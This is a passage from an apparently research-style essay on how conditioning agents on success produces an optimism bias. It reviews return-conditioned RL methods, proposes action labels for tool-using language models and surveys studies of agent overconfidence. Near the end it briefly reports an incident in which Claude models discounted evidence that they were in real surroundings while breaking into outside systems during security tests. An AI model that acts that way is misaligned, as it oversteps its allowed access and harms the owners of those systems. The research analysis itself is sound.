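where λ is positive. This solves the problem of reacting to new information, but it still assumes luck. In the database example, an agent that maximizes this quantity chooses the fast tool whenever λ is above about 0.24. The paper recovers average reward only in the limit as λ approaches zero.

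In the proof of that limit, 1/λ multiplies the KL penalty for changing the dynamics. As λ approaches zero, this penalty becomes infinite, so the best choice is to leave the dynamics unchanged.

An appendix adds a separate penalty for changing the policy, which shows the source of the optimism bias most clearly. In the trajectory posterior, changing the agent's actions and changing its luck carry the same penalty weight, β. The fixed-dynamics optimum keeps the weight β for actions but makes the weight for luck infinite. Ito and Kashima's parameter covers the same range, with ρ = −λβ on its risk-seeking side.

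The paper's practical algorithm, value belief propagation, passes messages between the parts of a large planning problem. It is approximate, and exact MAP and marginal MAP did better on small synthetic problems with little randomness. On tasks from a 2011 planning competition, it matched the best method overall in each of six domains. Four of those domains were nearly deterministic, and in the two with noticeable randomness it clearly outperformed a method based on marginal MAP.

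The algorithm needs known transition probabilities and a state that divides into small parts, each depending on only a few others. An agent's text history rarely has that structure, though a scheduling or inventory system it manages might. Separate penalties are easier to transfer because they can be used with any method that scores tool calls.

### Learning how the tools behave

So far the agent has known its tools' true probabilities, or has had enough data to average over them. When it has to learn them, reward can distort what it learns.

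Suppose a task needs 20 successful calls to a new tool, which works either 90% or 50% of the time. The agent considers both rates equally likely, and a pass is worth 5β. Conditioning on success makes the agent 95% sure that the tool is reliable before it makes any calls. Now suppose a log shows seven successes in ten calls. Bayes' rule applied to the log alone gives the 90% rate a probability of 33%. Conditioning on future success as well raises this to 90%, so the assumed success outweighs the evidence from the log.

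The remedy is to update beliefs about the environment from observed results and let reward affect only the choice of actions. *Dual Online Stein Variational Inference for Control and Dynamics* (Barcelos et al., 2021) describes a robot controller built along these lines. Recent measurements update its samples of the robot's physical parameters, and costs update its samples of control inputs.

A language-model agent could do the same by estimating each tool's reliability from logs of all runs, including failures. Using only the successful runs would bring back the error. But separation corrects only the beliefs, so an agent that plans with the optimistic backup will still choose the fast tool 82% of the time.

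### Doesn't an agent need optimism to explore?

Ito and Kashima note that risk-seeking policies can help balance exploration and exploitation, and *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* makes a similar point about unknown environments. If so, removing the optimism might make an agent explore too little.

The answer depends on why the agent is uncertain. Suppose it has 20 similar tasks and a familiar method that earns 0.5 on each. It could instead try a new service that has a 10% chance of earning 1 on the first task. In one version, the service either always works or never works, and the agent does not know which. In another, each call independently has a 10% chance of succeeding.

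| | Works always or never | Independent 10% chance per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average total from using only the familiar method | 10 | 10 |
| Average total if the agent tries the new service once and keeps it only if it always works | 10.55 | 9.60 |
| Optimistic value of the first call, β = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Trying the service is worthwhile only if the result will help with later tasks. The optimistic backup gives the first call the same value whether or not the result will help, slightly more than the familiar method's 0.5. When the outcomes are independent, it keeps giving every call that value, no matter how many have failed.

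In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) criticized control as inference for assuming luck. Their alternative applies the exponential only to the agent's uncertainty about the environment and takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) infer how likely each action is to be optimal, given what the agent does not know about its environment. In both approaches, the agent has less reason to explore as it learns.

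A language-model agent would need an estimate of how much it could still learn about a tool, for example from disagreement among several critics trained on different data. It would also need to remember what it learned between tasks, because otherwise a test call that helps only on later tasks is wasted. If a failed test could do lasting damage, the agent should try the tool in a copy of the environment first.

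The table gives each method's result on the database example at β = 1, assuming accurate estimates.

| Change to the inference problem | Chance of picking the fast tool | What a tool-using language model would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight actions by a critic's average return (MPO) | 4% after one round at η = 1 | A critic that scores each call before its result arrives |
| Tie the temperature to the critic's error (VIREL) | Approaches 0 as the critic improves | The same kind of critic, and a way to separate its error from the tool's randomness |
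| Make the evidence linear in reward | 41% after one round, 3% after ten | Bounded rewards, repeated rounds and a separate KL penalty |
| Alter the prior dynamics and rewards | 4% | Estimates of soft value before and after every tool result |
| Use Rényi divergence | 4% at ρ = 0, lower above it | Small values of ρ and enough data on rare losses |
| Set an infinite price on changing luck | 4% with a KL penalty, 0 without one | Averages over tool results; the paper's own algorithm also needs known probabilities and a compact state |
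| Learn the dynamics separately from reward | 82% if the planner still conditions on success | Complete tool logs, plus one of the other changes |

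## Can an agent be conditioned on its own skill and not on luck?

Developers can condition an agent on skill alone if the outcome they ask for carries no information about chance events. A run's final reward usually carries such information, so an agent asked for a high reward may gamble. Developers can avoid this by asking for actions with a high expected reward, as long as they estimate the expectation before the chance event happens.

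### Asking a model for a high return

Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces reinforcement learning with prediction. The model trains on recorded runs, learning to predict each action from the history and the return (total reward) that the run went on to collect. A developer then enters a desired return, and the model produces the actions that usually came before such a return. With perfect training, the policy is p_D(a | s, R), the conditional distribution of actions in the dataset D. Fine-tuning on successful runs learns the same kind of conditional distribution, but only for one outcome, success.

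*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how conditioning on return fails in a one-step gambling task. The dataset contains three actions in equal numbers. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time and loses 6 on average the other half, for a mean of −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that never returns 1. Two thirds of the runs that returned 1 therefore used the safe action, and one third used the second action. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies those proportions, so its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data can't help, because the model has already learned the correct conditional distribution.

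In the database example, a fast call earns 3 with 60% probability and −10 otherwise, while a safe call earns 1. A model asked for a return of 3 always makes the fast call and averages −2.2. A model asked for 1 always makes the safe call, because no fast call earned exactly 1. The best request is therefore 1, but the list of returns in the dataset doesn't show which ones the agent can reliably get.

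Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for learning from recorded runs are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

### When can an agent reliably get what it is asked for?

Let I(τ) be any summary of a run, such as its return, and let z be the value the developer asks for. Paster and colleagues call z "consistently achievable" if the conditioned policy gets I(τ) = z in every real run. Their Theorem 2.1 states that this holds if and only if, at every step,

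p_D(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = p_D(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, I(τ) = z)

In words, learning that a run ended in z must not change the probability of anything the environment does, given the history so far.

One direction of the proof follows from factoring the probability of a run into action factors and environment factors. By construction, the conditioned policy matches the action factors of the recorded runs that reached z. If the environment factors match too, real runs have the same distribution as those recorded runs, so they all reach z. In the earlier split of the divergence from the posterior, conditioning removes the action part, and the theorem's condition removes the tool-result part. The gambling task violates the condition because a return of 1 implies that any gamble paid off.

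The policy must also remember the whole history. Paster and colleagues first assumed that the current state was enough, but corrected their theorem after *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. In the counterexample, an agent makes two yes/no choices in an environment with no randomness, and z records whether the choices match. An agent without memory, asked for matching choices, makes each at random and matches only half the time. A language model that reads its full transcript meets the memory requirement, but one that drops old messages to save space may not.

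### Grouping runs by what the agent did

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, replaces a run's return with the average return of similar runs. It has three phases:

1. A network assigns each run to a group. It tries to make the agent's actions easy to predict from the group, but the environment's responses no easier to predict.
2. A second network estimates the average return in each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and that average.

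The first phase is a contest between two networks. One predicts the next state from the history and the group. The grouping network is trained against it, with the loss

−c log p(a_t | s_t, group) + log p(s_{t+1} | history, group)

where c was between 0.01 and 0.05 in the experiments. The second term penalizes groups that help predict chance events. Putting every run in one group would satisfy that term, so the first term rewards groups that distinguish what the agent did.

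In the gambling task, a good grouping has one group per action. Their average returns are −5, −2.5 and 1, so an agent asked for a return of 1 always takes the safe action. When nothing is random, every run can have its own group, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the data comes from a strong player and half from a player who relies on this mistake and only stacks pieces in that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1 in every task. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a standard method that learns cautious estimates of average return.

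| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four score of 0.80 is doubtful. Paster and colleagues list it in their table, but write in the text that return conditioning could not exceed 0.2. A simpler network with the same conditioning scored 0.24, which fits the lower figure. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps did not improve Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's returns closer to the target returns.

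ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to hyperparameters. In the gambling task, agents did worse when their groups helped the network predict chance outcomes, as the theorem implies.

### Removing luck from a description of the future

Yang and colleagues raise two further objections to ESPER. It ignores randomness in the rewards themselves, and it can mix two very different behaviors that happen to have the same average return. Their method conditions on a learned description of the future, z, instead of a number. During training, z may depend on the whole run, but it must satisfy

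MI(r_t; z | history, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_{t+1}; z | history, a_t) = 0

at every step, where the history includes the current state. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps predict another. So z can describe what the agent will do but not whether it will be lucky. To act, the method samples many values of z, estimates the average return V(z) of each, and uses the best. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals V(z) if the constraints hold, the data matches the environment and training is exact.

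Adding a KL penalty that limits how much z reveals about the future is simpler, but Yang and colleagues explain why it doesn't work well. The penalty limits information about the agent's actions and information about luck alike, so a strong penalty removes both and a weak one leaves information about luck in z.

The simplest test in Dichotomy of Control has two slot machines. The good one pays 1 with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p, but the recorded player chose the good one with probability p. If p is 0.1, the recorded wins come equally often from both machines, so a policy conditioned on winning picks each half the time and wins 50% of the time. Always picking the good machine would win 90% of the time. The paper's method found the best policy at every p tested, from 1,000 samples. With the same base policy and β = 0.2, the fixed-dynamics optimum picks the good machine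 86% of the time, so the base policy's preference for the bad machine does not by itself explain the conditioned policy's failure.

On FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, Decision Transformer was little better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. It also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder ones such as a humanoid. But unlike methods based on value functions, Dichotomy of Control can't combine the good parts of different runs.

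### Robots conditioned on better-than-expected actions

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a large robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and outputs arm movements. The paper's method, RECAP, conditions each action on whether its advantage was high.

The data came from a policy π_ref, here a mixture of human demonstrators and earlier versions of the robot. V(s) is the average return of π_ref from state s, Q(s, a) is its average return after taking action a in that state, and the advantage is A = Q − V. The average advantage under π_ref is zero in every state. Shifting probability toward actions with higher advantage cannot lower that average, so the new policy's average return is at least as high as that of π_ref.

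Now let I = 1 if an action's advantage exceeds a threshold. Bayes' rule gives

p(I = 1 | s, a) / p(I = 1 | s) = π_ref(a | s, I = 1) / π_ref(a | s)

The left side never falls as the advantage rises, so we can use it to reweight π_ref:

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × [π_ref(a | s, I = 1) / π_ref(a | s)]^w

The exponent w sets how far the policy moves from π_ref. At w = 1 the policy is π_ref(a | s, I = 1), which a network can learn by supervised training on labelled actions. The true advantage depends only on the state and action, so once those are known, the label gives no information about what the environment will do next. Each step therefore meets Paster and colleagues' condition.

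The robot model reads the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each action. Amin and colleagues omit the label 30% of the time so that the model also learns π_ref. They always label human corrections as positive. A separate value network estimates how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. After training, the robot collects new runs and the process repeats.

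The tests of RECAP covered laundry, espresso making and assembling cardboard boxes. After training on its own runs, the model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it often got wrong at first. After two rounds of 600 runs each, it succeeded 97% of the time. On simple laundry, RECAP also completed far more tasks per hour than PPO or imitation with exponential advantage weights, using the same data.

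### How luck gets back into the advantage

These results show that RECAP works on real robots, but they do not show that it ignores luck, because Amin and colleagues estimate advantages from single runs. When they train on the robot's own experience, the estimate is

r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(s_{t+N}) − V(s_t)

with N = 50 steps, or about one second at the robot's 50 commands per second. This estimate equals the true advantage of a_t, plus the advantages of the next N − 1 actions, plus the luck in the next N responses from the environment. The value network averages over any luck after that. During the earlier pre-training stage, N covers the whole run, so all the later luck counts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has higher variance, but found that it works well with large and diverse data.

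Label noise is fairly harmless if it affects all actions equally, because better actions still get positive labels more often. It becomes dangerous when one action's results vary more than those of its alternatives.

In the database example, with each tool called half the time, the average reward is −0.6. A successful fast call therefore has an estimated advantage of 3.6, a safe call 1.6 and a failed fast call −9.4. If every estimate above zero counts as positive, the conditioned agent picks the fast tool 38% of the time. But Amin and colleagues set the pre-training threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data is positive. Successful fast calls make up the top 30% of runs in the example, so only they would count as positive. The agent would then always pick the fast tool, and its average reward would fall to −2.2. The guarantee of improvement doesn't cover this case because it applies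 only to true advantages, and these are estimates.

A second of robot movement probably contains fewer such gambles than a call to an unreliable server. But Amin and colleagues measured success and speed, not whether the robot preferred risky movements to safe ones with better average results.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) compares RECAP with FERT, a method that trains on successful runs from a fleet of robots. FERT trains more often on moments in those runs that resemble the moments before a failure. The table gives success rates from 120 trials per task.

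| Task | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

RECAP did worse than its starting policy on two tasks, though both drops are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also favors FERT, which kept collecting new runs for seven to eight hours on as many as 96 robots. RECAP got one round of training on a fixed dataset, with a smaller value network for each task, whereas Amin and colleagues sometimes used several rounds.

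FERT's advantage isn't evidence that copying successes handles luck better. Repeated training on pass/fail successes does favor actions that pass more often, but FERT's results also depended heavily on which successes it copied. With 16 robots, it reached 86.7% on phone packaging, but only 64.2%, below the starting policy, without its search for relevant moments.

Other recent robot methods also use labels that can reflect luck. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives every step of a successful run the highest value, 1.0, and conditions the robot on 1.0 when it acts, so a lucky success gets the same label as a skillful one. The method raised average success after disturbances from 20% to 75%, but the paper does not compare it directly with RECAP.

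*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) sorts videos of demonstrations into groups and conditions the robot on a group, much as ESPER does. Nothing in the method prevents the groups from reflecting chance events. But a selector uses the rewards of new runs to learn which group to request, so it can learn to avoid a group whose good results came from luck.

### Labels for a tool-using language model

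For a language model, the natural unit to label is a whole message, which usually ends in a tool call. The developer would collect runs with real tools, including failures, and train two value estimates on their final outcomes. V(s_h) predicts the average reward from the transcript up to the point where the agent writes its message. Q(s_h, a_h) predicts it from the transcript including the message, but before the tool's result arrives. A message gets a positive label if Q − V is above a threshold. The model then trains on all its messages, each with its label in front and tool results masked. At run time, the developer inserts a positive label before every message.

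As with MPO's critic, the Q estimate must be made before the result is known. Labelling a call by how much V rises after the result would make the label depend on luck, as RECAP's estimate does. The table shows what different labels would do in the database example.

| Label the agent is asked for | Chance of picking the fast tool | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A return of 3 | 100% | −2.20 |
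| Realized return in the top 30% | 100% | −2.20 |
| Realized return above average | 38% | −0.20 |
| Expected return above average | 0% | 1.00 |
| Random label that depends on expected return, β = 1 | 4% | 0.87 |

The last row recovers the fixed-dynamics optimum. Suppose each message gets a positive label with probability exp((Q(s, a) − Q_max)/β), where Q_max is the highest Q value available from that history. Conditioning on a positive label then gives

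p(a | s, positive) ∝ π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

If Q is the fixed-dynamics value, which assumes the agent will also choose well later, this is exactly the best KL-regularized policy. So the Bayesian reading still works for agents if the evidence is a label on the agent's action, not the success of the whole run.

The main difficulty is estimating values accurately, as it is in MPO. If a developer estimated Q by averaging five runs of each call, the agent asked for above-average actions would still pick the fast tool 25% of the time. A value network would also have to learn about rare failures from few examples.

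Labels based on the current policy can also favor a choice that becomes the worse one as the agent's skills improve. In the earlier web page example, the base model succeeds 30% of the time with the live page, which loads only half the time, and 20% of the time with the archive, which always loads. The first round of labels teaches the agent to read correctly, but also to choose the live page. The agent then succeeds 50% of the time, although it would now always succeed with the archive. The developer could discover this by omitting the label on the first call in some new runs, so that the agent still sometimes tries the archive.

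Paster and colleagues' theorem also suggests a way to check labels for luck. A developer can train one model to predict tool results from the transcript alone, and a second to predict them from the transcript plus the label on the latest call. If the second model predicts better on new runs, the label contains information about luck. In the database example, a label recording whether the run succeeded would predict the fast tool's result perfectly, while a label based on Q would not improve the prediction.

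The experiments with ESPER, Dichotomy of Control and RECAP used games, simulated control tasks and robots, so they do not test language models that call tools with random results. A direct test could train three copies of an agent on the same runs, labelling messages by the final outcome for the first copy, by V after the tool result for the second, and by Q before the tool result for the third. If the analysis above is right, only the third copy should reliably avoid a tool that sometimes gives a higher reward but has a lower average reward.

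## Do today's agents expect too much success, and is this bias the cause?

Today's agents overestimate how often they will succeed, by 34 to 55 percentage points in one test of coding agents. But no measurement so far links this overestimate to the optimism bias, and several results fit other explanations better. No published study seems to include the experiment that would settle the question.

### Before, during and after a coding task

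Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial software changes. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated how likely the first was to succeed. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a separate version of the final review, the copy was prompted to find bugs before giving its estimate.

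| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude's estimate at the three-quarter point is the only one in the table that is too low. The agents' growing doubt during a run did not help predict failure, because average confidence in runs that later succeeded stayed within five points of confidence in runs that later failed. Confidence was high again at the final review, perhaps because the reviewer saw a tidy patch but not the difficulties in producing it.

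Asking for bugs lowered the final estimates by 12 to 15 points. For GPT, the drop was about the same for good and bad patches, so subtracting a constant from its estimates would have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger for bad patches than for good ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude), but with only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance.

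### Other agents, other tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same tendency in three experiments. In the simplest, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate.

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 if the model solved a problem and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose the problems so that a model could solve half of them. After seeing their own failures, the models still predicted success more than half the time. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and earned more. All the models chose roughly rationally given their inflated estimates, with some aversion to risk.

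In the third experiment, ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call while working on SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than SWE-bench Pro. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident during the task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during runs, so the trend seems to depend on the model, the task and who gives the estimate.

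Later work extends the result beyond programming. Halfway through long search tasks, agents in *Last Step Matters* (2026) put their chance of success at 77% on average, but succeeded 31% of the time. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models controlling embodied agents began almost certain of success and lowered their forecasts as they worked, but generally still overestimated their chances. More reasoning doesn't seem to help. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), it had virtually no effect on how much agents overestimated their scores, and the reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested forecast no better than the others.

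### Teaching agents to forecast

Training can remove much of the error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence after every action in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The training used GRPO, which already records which runs succeed. Hathidara added a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability of success.

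Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate at that level of confidence, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, while task success stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success is rare. Average confidence per step fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs (failed runs are longer, so they contribute more steps). An agent that always stated 6% confidence would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence would not distinguish good runs from bad ones.

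Hathidara's agent learned more than its average success rate. Of the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49% before training. This gain came from recognizing hard tasks sooner. Training did not make the agent better at telling which of two attempts at the same ALFWorld task would succeed, although a similar agent improved at this in the early steps of TextWorld, another text game.

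In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a small separate model to estimate confidence from the token probabilities of whole runs, without changing the agent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, calibration error was 0.66 for the agents' stated confidence and 0.03 for the separate model's. The chance of ranking a successful run above a failed one rose only from 61% to 64%, so here too the method mostly corrected average confidence.

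Neither result identifies the cause of the overconfidence, because feedback on real outcomes corrects an inflated forecast whatever inflated it. Hathidara's control run, which rewarded success and correct formatting but not calibration, is slightly more informative. Its calibration error barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.43, which is consistent with the earlier analysis that policy gradients on real runs don't teach an agent to expect luck. But its success rate didn't rise either, so training may have changed the agent too little to show an effect.

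### Does this look like an expectation of luck?

If agents were overconfident because they counted on lucky tool results, their overconfidence should shrink as the results come in and disappear after the last one. In the earlier example of 20 calls in a row, the forecast is 83 points too high before the first call and 10 points too high before the last. Kaddour and colleagues did not find this pattern. GPT overestimated its success rate by 35 points before the run and 38 after it, and Claude by 37 and 34. Gemini's overestimate fell from 77 points to 55, but the patch was final by then, so counting on lucky tool results can't explain the remaining 55.

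Conditioning an agent on its own success also distorts its beliefs about hidden facts, and the test result was hidden from the reviewer, which couldn't run the tests. But a reviewer's success doesn't depend on the patch passing, so this conditioning wouldn't lead it to expect a pass unless training had taught the model to expect success in general. That would be a much broader fault than misjudging the dynamics.

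The reviews of other models' patches support the same conclusion. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, which fits GPT's better record better than it fits a preference for one's own work. All four estimates were well above the success rates in the full set of tasks. Overconfidence on the short Python problems in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment is also hard to explain by luck, since the model writes the whole program and calls no tools.

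The risk aversion that Barkan and colleagues measured is consistent with the optimism account. In the 20-call example, an agent with the posterior's beliefs forecasts a 95% chance of earning 1, but the optimistic backup gives the attempt a value of only 0.59. Someone who took the forecast at face value would therefore call the agent cautious.

The best evidence linking overconfidence to randomness comes from *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They compared a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning with tools, looking only at questions that all three versions got wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, average confidence in the wrong answers rose from 86% to 91% with web search and to 97% after training. On 2024 competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 92% with a code interpreter and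 to 87% after training. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search results being noisy and code execution being deterministic.

That is roughly the pattern the optimism account predicts, but the details don't fit well. The model states its confidence after answering, when there are no pending search results to be optimistic about. The search training followed Search-R1, whose retriever is deterministic, so "noisy" here means that the content is unreliable, not that retrieval is random. Search-R1 also uses policy gradients, which should not create the bias. A simpler explanation is that a failed program reveals a mistake, while a plausible but irrelevant web page looks like support. The two kinds of tool were also tested on different questions, which may account for part of the difference.

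### Other explanations

Base models are often well calibrated, but later preference training can undo this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times and measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. When base models answered directly, their confidence usually matched their accuracy. In one model family, supervised fine-tuning largely preserved this match, but DPO broke it.

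Even without tools, reward can make a model give an answer more often than that answer is right. Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and on such questions the first is right 60% of the time. If the first answer's reward is 0.5 higher, the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.2 gives that answer 95% of the time, but it is still right only 60% of the time. The posterior has changed how often the model chooses each answer, as it is meant to, so those frequencies no longer measure uncertainty.

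*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a similar loss in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. On multiple-choice questions, tuning and the chat format together raised calibration error by about 16 points. The tuned models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own message than when a user supplied it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards confident guessing.

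But preference training can't be the only cause of this optimism. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a base model recognized 19.0% of the research proposals that experts had rated unsound, and its instruction-tuned version recognized 19.2%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in everyday scenarios, and 14 leaned toward success. Comparing base models with their chat versions showed that later training had made every Qwen model less optimistic and every Llama model more optimistic. If reward training always taught models to expect good outcomes, both families should have become more optimistic.

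A model trained on few failures will rarely predict failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict what will happen when a robot acts. After more training on the official data, one model predicted success for 80% of the failed actions in a test set. Xu and colleagues then altered successful demonstrations, ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, and trained on the results. After this training, the model predicted success for 30% to 43% of failed actions across four runs. In the main comparison, the share of successful actions that it wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. Part of the change was therefore a general shift toward predicting failure, but the model also became much better at distinguishing successful actions from failed ones. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction specifies that the robot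 fails to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video shows it lifting the carton.

Language models may have the same problem, since public code repositories mostly contain accepted fixes. This explanation overlaps with the optimism account, because training on the tool results of successful runs teaches a model the posterior's overly favorable dynamics. The two explanations differ when the selection happened earlier, for reasons unrelated to the agent's reward.

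Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an ordinary reviewer notes what is good about a patch and seldom tries to break it. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer prompted to hunt for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the new field and gave it 25%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. The effect of the bug-hunting prompt fits this idea, but nobody tested the habit of looking for support separately, and the uniform drop in GPT's estimates could come from the prompt's more negative tone.

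An agent that compares several plans will tend to choose one it has overrated, even if neither reward training nor a prior has biased its forecasts. Suppose ten plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the agent's forecasts are unbiased with a typical error of 10 points. The highest of the ten forecasts will then average about 65%. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found this pattern in a strategy game where a language model predicted the board after each candidate move. The predicted gain from choosing the best move grew with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not.

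Incidents from deployment don't separate these causes either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that Claude models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real when they broke into outside systems during security tests. But the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, so this convenient false belief could have come from that instruction, from earlier training in simulators or from reward.

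### What the optimism account predicts

The optimism account makes narrower predictions than "agents are overconfident". It says that an agent will overrate the chance of a good tool result in particular. If a good result is worth D more than a bad one, conditioning on success changes the forecast to

forecast odds = true odds × exp(D/β)

The error should therefore grow with D/β and disappear when the agent can work out the result in advance. It should also be larger after filtered fine-tuning than after masked policy gradients.

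Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran probably the closest existing experiment, in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games with known odds. Each try of a key usually has an 80% chance of opening a chest, but the key never works on some chests, which need a hammer. For a chest type that needs the hammer 5% of the time, a player should try the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these rates to 10% and 77%, moving both choices in the right direction.

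This is encouraging for policy gradients, but it is little evidence about optimism. The reward was pass/fail and the agent faced a last-chance decision, so conditioning on success would also favor the better tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, did not compare the result with filtered fine-tuning, and measured choices rather than forecasts.

### A direct test

A better test would give the agent a choice where the option with the highest possible reward has the lower average reward. Suppose a fast tool works 60% of the time, earning 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, while a safe tool always earns 0.7. The agent initially chooses each tool half the time. The table gives the predictions for three values of β.

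| β | Posterior forecast that the fast tool works | Posterior chance of picking it | Fixed-dynamics chance of picking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 54% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 73% | 38% |

All copies of the agent would first train on unfiltered logs, with tool results included in the loss, until they forecast a success rate near 60% and used both tools equally. Equal use matters at the start because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that when a model almost never tried the hammer, reinforcement learning made it use the hammer even less, which could look like misplaced trust in the key. Near that boundary, training runs with the same settings could also produce opposite results, so each arm would need several runs.

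The copies would then receive different training at β = 0.2. In the filtered arms, the developer would keep each run with probability exp((reward − 1)/β).

| Training after the shared start | Predicted chance of picking the fast tool | Predicted forecast that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 60% |
| KL-regularized policy gradient, tool results masked | 38% | 60% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, tool results masked | 73% | 60% |
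| Filtered fine-tuning, tool results in the loss | 73% | 99.6% |

Forecasts in the two masked arms could drift from 60%, because the same weights produce both actions and forecasts. Another copy of the model should get ordinary preference training on answers written without tools. If its tool forecasts rose as much as those in the last row, a loss of calibration would be the better explanation.

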